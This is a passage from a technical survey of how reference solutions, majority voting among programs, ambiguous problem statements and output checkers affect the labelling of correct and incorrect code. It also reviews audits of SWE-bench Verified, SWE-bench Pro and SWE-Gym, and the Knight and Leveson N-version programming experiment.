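Increasing the number of solutions from four to sixteen reduced the error by only 0.74 percentage points, and on the CodeChef tasks it didn't reduce the error at all. If the errors were independent, the reduction would have been much larger. Assuming that a tie counts as an error and all wrong outputs match, an error of 5.61% with four voters means that each solution is wrong on about 10% of tests. Sixteen such voters with independent errors would produce a wrong output less than once in 10,000 tests, but the actual rate was almost one in twenty. As the number of voters grows, the error approaches the share of inputs on which the most common answer is wrong, and that share depends on the model.

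Mixing models helped somewhat. In a second test, 7.45% of outputs were wrong with two solutions from R1 and two from Qwen3-235B, compared with 10.09% with four from R1. With four from each model, 7.06% were wrong. Both tests used 500 tasks from TACO-verified, but in the first, four R1 solutions had produced wrong outputs only 5.61% of the time. Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two R1 results, which is larger than the gain from mixing.

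A correct program fails if even one of the 20 expected outputs is wrong. With 5.27% of outputs wrong, about two thirds of the tasks would contain at least one wrong output if the errors fell at random, but only one in twenty would if they were packed into as few tasks as possible. The errors probably cluster, because with eight candidates, the solution that the procedure chose as reference failed 7.85% of the checked tests but passed all 20 in 85% of the tasks. Randomly scattered failures would have left only about 20% of the tasks without one. A reference is wrong if it fails any test, so the share of tasks in which it failed at least one, 15%, is more relevant than the 7.85% that Wu and colleagues give as the error rate of the chosen solutions.

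### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers proposed voting for safety-critical software long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the standard test of whether such versions fail independently.

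Twenty-seven students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program to the same specification without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. It reports 241 results, nearly all of them intermediate. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. All the versions then ran on a million further inputs. A version was counted as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a 28th program, the "gold program".

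The versions were good. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 702 inputs in a million. To test for independence, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which version i failed. If the failures are independent, the probabilities that no version fails and that exactly one fails on a given input are

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇) and P₁ = Σ pᵢP₀ / (1 − pᵢ),

so two or more should fail together on a million × (1 − P₀ − P₁) inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that revisits the data, puts this number at 127. Two or more versions actually failed together on 1,255 inputs.

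The published counts also show how this affects a three-version vote, which fails if at least two of the versions fail.

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| Single version, average | 702 |
| Vote of three, average, if failures were independent | 1.1 |
| Vote of three, average, in fact | 37 |

Voting cut failures to about a nineteenth, which is a large gain, but independence would have cut them to less than a six-hundredth.

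Many people make mistakes of this kind. Some students tested whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but not at the limited precision that the task prescribed. Knight and Leveson attribute neither mistake to the specification. All the common faults they analysed affected versions from both universities.

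The gold program could have been wrong too, though Knight and Leveson thought this very unlikely, since it had run on several million earlier test cases and a team had reviewed its code. Their results also support trusting it, because no more than eight of the 27 versions ever failed on the same input, so at least 19 agreed with the gold program every time. Any error in it must therefore be one that at least 19 students also made. This means a vote can be a good way to check a reference, even if it is a poor replacement for one.

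### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected to the experiment. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually and that a stricter project at UCLA had given different results. Knight and Leveson quote these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* and answer that the UCLA project counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. In a NASA study, researchers built 20 versions by a method closely related to UCLA's, tested for independence and also rejected it. This answers the objection well, because the NASA study used the kind of discipline that the critics had found missing.

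Knight and Leveson add that counting the faults versions share does not show how often they fail together. Many of the faults that made their versions fail together were in unrelated parts of the programs and looked nothing alike. The cosine fault, on the other hand, rarely caused the four versions that had it to fail together. Reading the code of several solutions is therefore a poor way to judge whether their votes are independent.

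Joseph also argued that a vote produces a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors on the same input. If three versions print three different outputs, there is no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, which is true of a missile defence system. But someone building a test suite can discard that input, so their figure of 37 failures per million overstates how often a vote would produce a wrong expected output. However, discarding inputs tends to remove the difficult ones that a suite needs, because programs are most likely to disagree on those.

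Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software requires. Labels need far less reliability, and an error rate of around 5% is easy to measure the way Wu and colleagues did, on tasks with trusted outputs.

### Shared errors among language models

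Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by language models. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running a total of 23 models, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these never failed on a million further inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

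Most of these failures came from one mistake. Some of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these versions sometimes reported that the points didn't fit when they did. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in code from several companies' models.

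The average number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for votes of three, which Ron and colleagues see as strong evidence for voting. Voting mostly helped by outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for 218 of the 387. The other 47 versions averaged 173 failures. Voting did much less against the common mistake, because a vote of three still fails if two of the voters share it.

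Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a larger study, with twelve models and 224 contest-style problems. They took pairs of programs for the same problem and compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance, which is F₁F₂/T if the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests. On average, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, and only 27% when the same model had written all three.

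The formula treats every test as equally hard, so part of the excess may reflect hard tests that many programs fail for different reasons. Shared failures make voting less reliable whatever their cause, although different wrong outputs are less likely to produce a wrong label than identical ones. The result for edge cases is more worrying, because that is where test writers most need a trustworthy expected output.

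Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. Outside programming, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that voting among 15 models gave the right answer to 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement is chance because multiple-choice questions offer few wrong options, whereas a program can print almost anything.

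Shared training data may explain part of the overlap. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), seven models completed code at places where programmers had once introduced bugs, and 44% of the bugs they produced were identical to the historical ones. Models that have learned from the same faulty code are likely to reproduce the same faults, and if enough of them share a bug, a vote among them selects its output as the expected one.

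### When one reference makes both the labels and the tests

How a faulty reference affects a measured false-positive rate depends on whether it also supplied the expected outputs of the suite being evaluated. Suppose an experimenter uses the overflowing reference for the closest-to-zero task to label programs, and the suite contains the input 1, 2, 50,000.

| Program | Suite's outputs come from a correct reference | Suite's outputs come from the same faulty reference |
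|---|---|---|
| 64-bit version (correct, labelled incorrect) | passes and counts as a false positive | fails and counts as a wrong program caught |
| 32-bit version (incorrect, labelled correct) | would fail, but isn't in the set | would pass, but isn't in the set |

If only the labels are faulty, the measured rate is too high, because a correct program that passes the suite is counted as a false positive. If the same reference produced both the labels and the suite, the correct program's failure is counted as a correct rejection, and the 32-bit version, a real false positive, is not counted. The measured rate can then be zero for a suite that rejects the correct program and accepts the incorrect one. The size of the error in either case depends on how many such programs there are.

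This reversal happens only if the suite contains an input that triggers the fault. If all its inputs are small numbers, the 64-bit version passes no matter which reference supplied the expected outputs, and it counts as a false positive.

A fault is easier to notice when it affects the suite's outputs but not the labels. The 32-bit version then has the right label, passes, and correctly counts as a false positive, while programs labelled correct start to fail. When the labels share the fault, they agree with the suite, so nothing in the measurement looks wrong. Detecting the fault then takes outside evidence, such as a separately written second reference like the one Liu and colleagues produced for HumanEval.

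## Problem statements that allow more than one reading

If two programmers understand a task differently, their reference solutions can print different answers even though neither contains a bug. Comparing the solutions reveals the disagreement, but debugging them won't settle it.

### Three classes of programs

A *reading* of a task statement is a rule that determines, for every permitted input, which outputs are right. The *reasonable readings* are those that a competent person could still hold after considering the whole statement, including its samples and constraints. Every program then belongs to one of three classes:

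- *wrong on every reading*, if each reasonable reading has some input on which the program's output is wrong;
- *right on every reading*, if no reasonable reading has such an input;
- *reading-dependent*, if the program is right on at least one reasonable reading and wrong on at least one other.

The closest-to-zero statement calls for the positions of "two different elements" without specifying whether positions start at 0 or 1, or whether the elements must differ in value or only in position. This allows four readings, each of which requires a different output for the list 2, 2, 20, −15. The two 2s have the sum closest to zero, 4, but they qualify only if different elements can have equal values. Otherwise, the correct pair is 20 and −15, which add up to 5.

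| | Different positions | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from 1 | 1 2 | 3 4 |
| Counting from 0 | 0 1 | 2 3 |

No output for this list is right on more than one of the four readings, so no program can be right on all of them, even if all four are reasonable. A worked sample can rule out some readings. If the statement gives "2 4" as the answer for 8, −3, 14, 5, −20, positions must start at 1, because −3 and 5 would be at positions 1 and 3 if counting started at 0. But all the values in that sample differ, so it doesn't show what "different elements" means. With this sample in the statement, three programs that count from 1 fare as follows.

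| Program | Output for 2, 2, 20, −15 | Different positions | Different values | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every pair | 1 2 | right | wrong | reading-dependent |
| Tries every pair of unequal values | 3 4 | wrong | right | reading-dependent |
| Picks the two smallest absolute values | 1 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong on every reading |

The last program is wrong even on the position reading, because it fails on 10, 1, 2, −10. That list has no repeated values, so it is a counterexample whichever way "different" is read.

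If the constraints guaranteed that all n integers were distinct, the first two programs would behave identically on every permitted input, and both would be correct under every reading. An ambiguous phrase therefore affects labels only if its readings lead to different correct outputs for some permitted input.

### Details that a competent reader can infer

Competent readers infer many of the details that a problem statement leaves out. Almost every statement omits something, so a reader who refused to infer anything could call almost all of them ambiguous. Suppose the constraints of the closest-to-zero task allow the list 5, 5. If "different" refers to values, this list has no answer, and the statement specifies no output for that case. A careful reader would therefore conclude that "different" refers to positions.

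Requirements engineers, who study written descriptions of what software must do, distinguish *nocuous* ambiguities, which lead readers to different interpretations, from innocuous ones. According to *Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells* (2024), Chantree and colleagues used several readers to confirm which ambiguities were nocuous. One can therefore measure ambiguity by giving people the text and comparing their interpretations.

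Experienced readers interpret the same statement differently. Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, asked 104 people who work with requirements to interpret 12 conditional clauses, and found no single way to translate them into logic. For example, "If the input is invalid, print −1" leaves open whether −1 may also be the answer to a valid input.

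In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), an automated system translated each of 64 requirements for a haemodialysis machine into logic five times. For 12 of them, the translations were not all equivalent. Two of the requirements set air-detection thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so a flow of exactly 200 falls under both, and a tester who tried only 100 and 300 would miss the overlap. After an automatic clarification step, all the translations agreed, but they could agree and still differ from what the engineers meant.

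Repository tasks leave much more to inference. In SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, the task statement is an *issue*, which is a bug report or feature request. A developer later resolved the issue with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, which supplies both the gold patch and the tests. A model receives the issue and the repository but not these *hidden tests*. People wrote the issues for colleagues who knew the project and could ask questions.

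Auditors of such tasks use different criteria to distinguish inference from ambiguity. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* calls an ambiguity reasonable if nearby code and the repository's conventions can resolve it, and otherwise calls it true underspecification. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, count an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer of the project asked for the missing information. They reason that a language model would probably struggle where an expert on the project did. An advantage of their rule is that it relies on a recorded event instead of the auditor's opinion. But it misses ambiguities that nobody noticed at the time, because a maintainer who takes one reading for granted has no reason to ask.

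### Is a reading-dependent program incorrect?

One can argue that this question has no answer. A program is incorrect if it violates the statement, but a statement imposes requirements only under some reading. A reading-dependent program is correct under one reasonable reading and incorrect under another. The statement excludes neither reading, since a reading it excluded wouldn't be reasonable, so nothing makes one verdict the true one. Harman and colleagues draw the same conclusion about tests on which engineers disagree.

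The first step is the weak point because it assumes that only the problem statement matters. Opponents can appeal to the author's intention, the hidden tests or the repository's conventions.

An appeal to *the author's intention* works well for a contest problem with a single author, because anyone can ask that person whether "different" refers to positions. It works less well for a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue's author reported that a function for solving equations modulo a prime misses the root zero. The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues, and its tests cover all three. A patch that only adds the missing root does what the issue's author asked for but not everything the pull request's author intended, so it fails these hidden tests.

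Sometimes the person writing a problem statement has not decided what the program should do. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user noticed that a function ignores its `copy` parameter and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The developers could have made the parameter work or declared the behaviour intended. After some discussion, they chose to keep ignoring it and to warn users that it would be removed. Nobody had intended this when the user wrote the issue. In a later version of SWE-bench, Wang and colleagues found six tasks whose pull requests address new problems that came up only in discussion.

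If *the hidden tests* define correctness, every program gets a definite verdict, which is why contestants accept a judge's decision even when they dislike it. But an issue in the astronomy library Astropy requests "an exception that tells the user which required columns are actually missing", and the hidden test requires one exact sentence that the issue doesn't contain. A patch that names the missing column in other words would be incorrect under this definition, even though it does everything the issue asks for. No test could be too strict, and φ would be zero whenever the hidden tests are the suite under evaluation.

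A shared *convention* can settle which reading is meant. Positions usually start at 1 in contest problems but at 0 in Python lists, so the context often shows which numbering to use. Convention helps less with a task from Vuls, a security scanner, in which the program has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The program was to use the name of the application's directory if it couldn't read the proper name. For a directory called `Sample.app`, two of the systems that attempted the task reported "Sample.app", while the test requires "Sample". The test's answer fits the way Macs usually hide the ending from users, but the instruction also required the program to preserve names exactly, which favours "Sample.app".

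Appeals to the author's intention, the tests, and convention each add a rule to the problem statement, but none refutes the argument about the statement itself. A label can be a fact relative to the added rule if there is one author with a settled intention, if the tests don't require more than the statement does, or if a convention covers the case. The safest set of known-incorrect programs contains only those that are wrong on every reading. An experimenter who wants to include programs whose correctness depends on the reading should state the rule used to label them, or leave them undetermined and compute the rate with and without them.

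A clearer problem statement prevents the ambiguity for future programs but can't settle whether earlier programs were labeled correctly. If the author adds "the two positions must differ; the values may be equal", the program that skips equal values is incorrect under the revised statement. Its programmer never saw that sentence, so the revision gives no reason to call the program incorrect under the original statement.

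### Audits of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove unclear tasks from SWE-bench. Ninety-three developers reviewed 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task and rated the severity of problems in its statement and tests from 0 to 3. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or more. By this rule, 38.3% of the statements were underspecified, and 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

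Because a single objection was enough to flag a statement, the 38.3% depends heavily on how much the reviewers agreed. The average reviewer objected to between 12.8% of the statements, if no two reviewers ever objected to the same one, and 38.3%, if they always agreed. OpenAI chose this rule because a reviewer can easily miss a problem, and accepted that it would discard some good tasks.

In February 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It covered 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem that they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

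- 35.5% had *narrow* tests, which enforce details of the implementation that the statement doesn't mention;
- 18.8% had *wide* tests, which check additional functionality, as in the SymPy task;
- 5.1% had other flaws.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. The issue is a request for type hints in the diagrams Pylint draws. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the gold patch introduced and that does not appear in the issue. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, the tests crash before they check anything.

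The 138 tasks had all passed the 2024 review, so three developers had checked each one and raised no serious objection. But they aren't typical of the benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failure. The 59.4% therefore can't be applied to all 500 tasks. Even if the other 362 were flawless, though, 82 of the 500 would be flawed, which is more than other reviewers found.

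| Reviewer | What counts as a flaw | Flawed share of the 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | the task is incorrect, ambiguous or impossible | 5–10% |
| Wang and colleagues | the pull request and the issue don't match | 13.6% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | serious flaws in the tests or the statement | at least 16.4% |

Epoch AI, a research institute, based its estimate partly on maintainers having accepted every fix. Their acceptance is a reason to trust the gold patch, but it doesn't show that the tests accept other correct patches. The other two estimates differ mostly in their standards. Wang and colleagues found only one task, the one from Astropy, whose tests require exact wording that the issue doesn't give. OpenAI's reviewers counted 49 tasks with narrow tests, a category that also includes tests requiring function names that the issue doesn't state.

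### Audits of SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which people had added requirements and interface descriptions to the issues. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and these then went through two separate reviews. In one, software agents inspected the repository, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher then made the final judgment, labelling 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they labelled 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter did not flag, so both counts leave out any broken tasks among them.

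The engineers and the pipeline agreed more often on whether a task was broken than on why. "Not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common label for any flagged task, but their categories overlapped with the pipeline's in only 74% of cases. The two differed most on tests that check too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers found this problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the pipeline in 4.1%. OpenAI doesn't report how often the five engineers agreed with one another.

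Some broken tasks have only one reasonable reading. One task is to write a function that formats entries of a table of contents as text. The statement specifies the exact spacing and gives examples with one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. A program that follows the statement fails because of one character, and it would be incorrect if the hidden tests decided what is correct.

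In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) set out to repair the benchmark. They call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. This definition leaves no room for programs that are correct under one reading of the instruction and incorrect under another. In their main audit, models and a human auditor flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking whether the objections were right. The team eventually repaired 68 of these tasks, discarded 89 and kept 43 unchanged. After a further review, test requirements that the instruction didn't state were the main reason for repairing or discarding 141 tasks, 19% of the whole benchmark.

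The team checked a revised instruction by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, write a solution from it. They kept the revision only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than asking an engineer whether the text seems clear, because people who know the intended answer tend to overlook other readings. But one success shows only that one reader found the intended reading. If 70% of engineers would find it, the revision has a 70% chance of passing even though 30% of later readers would misread it.

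The results suggest that many of the revisions worked. For example, no system had solved the Vuls task before its instruction included the removal of ".app", but all five systems in the comparison solved it afterwards.

### The audit of SWE-Gym

SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 repository tasks for training models. A model receives a reward if its patch passes the hidden tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) audits individual *assertions*, the single checks that make up a test. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rated every assertion that the original code fails and the gold patch must satisfy, and flagged those that might reject a correct patch.

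For each flagged assertion, both models had to write a *witness*, a patch that follows the issue but differs from the gold patch in the disputed detail, and run the tests on it. The task counted as flawed only if a witness failed the assertion and the model that wrote the witness judged it to be a reasonable reading of the issue. In 374 tasks, the models reviewed each other's witnesses and debated the case, mostly because they disagreed or were unsure. This cleared 171 of those tasks.

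Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models rated, 1,091 (55%) had at least one assertion that rejected a reasonable witness. Both models upheld the verdict for 963 of them, and the other 128 remained contested. Running the witness proves that the test rejects it, which is more than most audits establish, but only a model's judgment supports the claim that the witness is reasonable.

One contested task comes from MONAI, a library for medical imaging. The issue describes a conversion function that adds an unwanted dimension to "a numpy array with 0 dims", and it explains the cause using the integer 2 as an example. The hidden test also converts a plain integer. On one model's reading, the issue concerns only arrays, so the test checks behavior outside its scope. On the other model's reading, a patch that still converts integers incorrectly hasn't removed the cause. Both readings are defensible,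 so a patch that fixes only arrays is a reading-dependent program.

To check the models' verdicts, two of the human researchers judged 45 flagged assertions without seeing those verdicts. In 33 cases, both found that neither the issue nor the repository settled the disputed detail. These included all 8 assertions from tasks that the model in training never solved, but only 25 of the 37 from tasks that it sometimes solved. Among 30 unflagged assertions, one researcher found 3 such cases and the other found 1. The audit therefore seems to miss few unfair assertions but flags some details that a competent reader could infer.

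Flaws are more common in tasks that models fail to solve. Zhang and colleagues had a small model attempt each of 512 sampled original tasks eight times. Of the 77 tasks that it never solved, 74% were flawed, compared with 20% of the 435 that it solved at least once. The figures are 68% and 13% when counting only verdicts that both auditing models upheld. Human labels by Wang and colleagues show a similar gap, at 61% against 21%. The auditing models did not see how often a task had been solved when they rated its assertions, so they can't have inferred a flaw from a low score.

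Zhang and colleagues added missing requirements to the issues when they could do so without giving away the solution. On average, the small model then solved each repaired task in 2.1 more of its eight attempts, while repeated measurements on unchanged tasks showed no gain. In one task, adding the text of an error message raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven. Some of the improvement may come from hints, since an added requirement can also reveal where the fix belongs.

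These findings are a problem for anyone who builds a known-incorrect set from patches that fail hidden tests. Never-solved tasks made up 15% of the sample but, judging by the small model's pass rate, accounted for about 29% of the failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues also removed the flagged assertions, where they could, from the sample's flawed tasks and reran the patches that had failed during training. At least 19.5% of those patches then passed. Some of them may still be wrong in other ways, but failing the original tests isn't evidence of that.

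One task shows how much this can distort a measurement. The issue is a request for one function in Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, to return its results in pages. The hidden tests require the same of a second function that the issue does not mention. Of 40 patches from training, 39 failed, and 30 of those failed only the test for the second function. If the 39 were used as the known-incorrect set, a fair suite that tested only the requested function would pass those 30. Its measured false-positive rate would be at least 77%, even if it rejected every patch that was actually wrong.

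Zhang and colleagues also looked for wrong patches that pass the tests. They collected 1,854 distinct passing patches from tasks that had survived the audit, and both models labelled each patch without seeing the gold patch or the tests. A patch counted as wrong only if both models called it incorrect and a script confirmed that it broke something, by producing the same output with the original code and the gold patch but a different output with the patch in question. One such patch, for the data library pandas, ignored the `into` argument, which the original code respected.

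| Outcome | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|
| Confirmed wrong | 26.1% |
| Both models say correct | 36.6% |
| Undetermined | 37.3% |

The undetermined patches include 172 that both models classified as incorrect without a confirming script. The models often disagreed, with GPT classifying 1,088 patches as incorrect and Claude only 705. The rule also misses incomplete fixes, because a patch that leaves part of the bug in place doesn't break anything that worked before. The true share of incorrect patches may therefore be well above 26.1%.

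The confirmed figure may also be too high. When the two researchers judged 15 of the confirmed-wrong patches, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other agreed that 12 were. If those proportions held for all 484 confirmed patches, the share would fall to between 17 and 21%, though 15 patches are too few for a precise estimate. A script can prove that a patch changes some behaviour, but someone still has to decide whether the task required that behaviour to stay the same.

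These percentages are w, the share of passing patches that are wrong, not the false-positive rate φ. Calculating φ also requires the number of wrong patches that failed. Given the 484 patches that passed and were confirmed wrong, φ would be 33% if 1,000 wrong patches had failed and 9% if 5,000 had failed.

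## Problems with many valid outputs and the programs that check them

A task statement with only one reasonable reading may still allow several correct outputs for the same input. Suppose that "two different elements" in the closest-to-zero task means elements at different positions. In the list 3, −1, −5, 12, the first two elements add up to 2, and the first and third add up to −2. These sums are equally close to zero, and every other pair's sum is further away. The statement doesn't specify which pair's positions to print or in which order, so "1 2", "2 1", "1 3" and "3 1" are all correct.

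Two correct programs can print different answers here because of a single character. Both try every pair in the same order. One replaces its stored pair only if the new sum is closer to zero (`<`), so it prints "1 2". The other also replaces it if the sums are equally close (`<=`), so it prints "1 3". If the expected output is "1 2" and the judge compares the output to it as text, the second program fails.

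Short random lists hardly ever contain ties, so a test writer who tries only short lists won't notice the problem. Long lists nearly always contain them. A list of 200,000 random integers, each within a billion of zero, has about 20 billion pairs, and each pair has about a one in two billion chance of adding up to exactly zero. On average, ten pairs do, and the chance that fewer than two do is only about 1 in 2,000. On almost every such list, a text comparison rejects any correct program that outputs a different pair from the reference solution. Test writers can't leave out long lists, because they need them to catch slow programs.

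Storing every correct output doesn't work either, because there can be too many. If all 200,000 elements are zero, the task has almost 40 billion correct outputs. *Topological ordering*, a standard contest task, can have even more. The input is a set of items and some rules of the form "u comes before v", and the program must print all the items in an order that obeys the rules. The number of correct orders ranges from one, if the rules link the items in a single chain, to n!, if there are no rules. For 20 items, n! is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this task in *CodeContests+* to explain why judges need checkers, and estimate that about a quarter of the problems on the contest site Codeforces have multiple solutions.

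### What a checker does

A checker receives the test input, the program's output and the reference solution's output. For the closest-to-zero task, it could work as follows:

1. Read two whole numbers from the program's output. Reject the output if a number is missing or anything else follows.
2. Reject it if the two numbers are equal or either lies outside the range from 1 to n.
3. Add the elements at these positions and drop the sign.
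4. Do the same for the reference solution's pair.
5. Accept the output if the two results are equal and reject it if the program's result is larger. If the program's result is smaller, report that the reference is wrong.

Suppose a problem asks for the positions of two numbers in a list whose sum is closest to zero. For the list 3, −1, −5, 12, the reference solution may print "1 2", the positions of two numbers that add up to 2. The checker also accepts "3 1", because those numbers add up to −2, which is equally close to zero. It rejects "2 3", because those numbers add up to −6.

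This checker still depends on the reference, but only for the best possible sum. That makes some faulty references easier to detect. For the list 1, 2, 50,000, the overflowing reference from earlier prints "1 3". When a correct program prints "1 2", the checker's last step reports a fault in the reference instead of rejecting the program.

A checker for topological orderings needs no reference answer if the input guarantees that an order exists. It confirms that every item appears exactly once, records each item's position, and checks, for each rule that u must come before v, that u's position is earlier. This takes little time even when there are very many correct orders.

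A checker must do its steps in a sensible order. Wang and colleagues show a checker that a language model wrote for a problem about a garden. The program must cover some squares with concrete to connect certain important squares, while destroying as few flowers as possible. It prints the number of flowers lost and a plan of the garden. The checker rightly counts the flowers itself instead of trusting the printed number, but it compares this count with the reference's before it tests whether the plan connects the important squares. So if a program prints a plan with no concrete and a loss of zero, the checker reports a fault in the reference.

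Even tasks with one right answer may need a checker, because programs round decimal numbers differently. If p is the program's number, r the reference's and δ the tolerance, the usual rule is to accept p if

|p − r| ≤ δ · max(1, |r|).

This allows an absolute error of δ for small answers and a relative error of δ for large ones. Wang and colleagues' checkers set δ to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. If the right answer is two thirds, 0.666667 is off by about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so it passes at 10⁻⁶ but fails at 10⁻⁹. 0.6667 passes only at 10⁻⁴. A test writer who uses a different tolerance from the one in the problem statement may therefore reject correct programs or accept incorrect ones.

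### Checkers that must solve a hard problem

In one Codeforces problem, the program receives the lengths of many sticks and must choose four that form an isosceles trapezoid, or print −1 if no four do. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, give it as an example of a problem that needs a checker. The checker can easily confirm that the four chosen sticks are in the input, that two have the same length c, and that the lengths of the other two differ by less than 2c. But confirming that −1 is correct requires solving the original problem. In practice the checker relies on the reference program's answer, so if that program misses a solution, the checker accepts a wrong −1.

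Other outputs are hard to check even when they contain a complete solution. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that searches for counterexamples to contest programs, mentions checkers that must decide whether two graphs are the same apart from their node names. No known method is guaranteed to do this quickly for every pair of graphs. Validators can face similar difficulties. If the problem statement guarantees that a graph has a path visiting every node exactly once, the validator has to find such a path. A test writer can avoid this search by building the graph around a known path and keeping the path as proof.

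CodeHacker uses language models to write its checkers and validators. Shi and colleagues report that human experts had to intervene in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on difficult problems.

### Checkers that are too strict or too loose

A checker is too strict if it rejects a valid output, as a text comparison does when there are ties, and too loose if it accepts an invalid one. Shi and colleagues describe a problem in which the program has to write a number N as the sum of four different positive whole numbers, at least three of which are products of two different primes. One incorrect program always prints 6, 10, 14 and N − 30. This works for every solvable N except 36, 40 and 44, where the last number repeats one of the others. If a checker tested the sum and the products of primes but not whether the four numbers differ, it would accept this program on every input, and adding more tests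 could not expose the fault.

Fixing a checker that accepts wrong outputs can make it reject correct ones. In another problem, the program has to split a phone number into groups of two or three digits separated by hyphens. The CodeContests+ checker deletes all spaces from the output and ignores an empty group at the end, so it accepts "12-34-". Shi and colleagues replaced it with one that examines every character. The new checker rejects the extra hyphen but also rejects a space at the end of the line, which Wang and colleagues say a checker should ignore.

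Wang and colleagues found that their model-written checkers erred mostly by rejecting correct answers. To catch such errors, they ran each checker on the sample from the task statement, using the sample output as both the program's output and the reference output. This catches checkers that crash or misread the format. But a checker that accepts only exact copies of the reference output, or one that accepts everything, still passes.

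### Validators and invalid inputs

Validators can also be too strict or too loose, and Shi and colleagues give an example of each from CodeContests+. In a problem about computer memory, block sizes are powers of two, starting with 2⁰ = 1. The validator required an exponent of at least 1, so it rejected every test with a block of size 1. Another problem, about party guests, allows up to 2,000 people and 100,000 friendships, but its validator allowed every possible pair to be friends, which is 1,999,000 friendships. A correct program that is fast enough for 100,000 friendships may run out of time on twenty times as many.

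The effect of each error depends on whether the faulty program helped to produce the labels or belongs to the suite under evaluation.

| Fault | Effect on the labels | Effect in the suite under evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Checker too strict | Correct programs enter the known-incorrect set | Correct programs fail, and so do some incorrect ones whose outputs were valid |
| Checker too loose | Incorrect programs stay out of the set | Incorrect programs pass |
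| Validator too loose | Correct programs that fail on invalid inputs enter the set | Correct programs fail, and so do some incorrect ones that handle every valid test |
| Validator too strict | Programs that fail only on the discarded inputs stay out of the set | Those programs pass |

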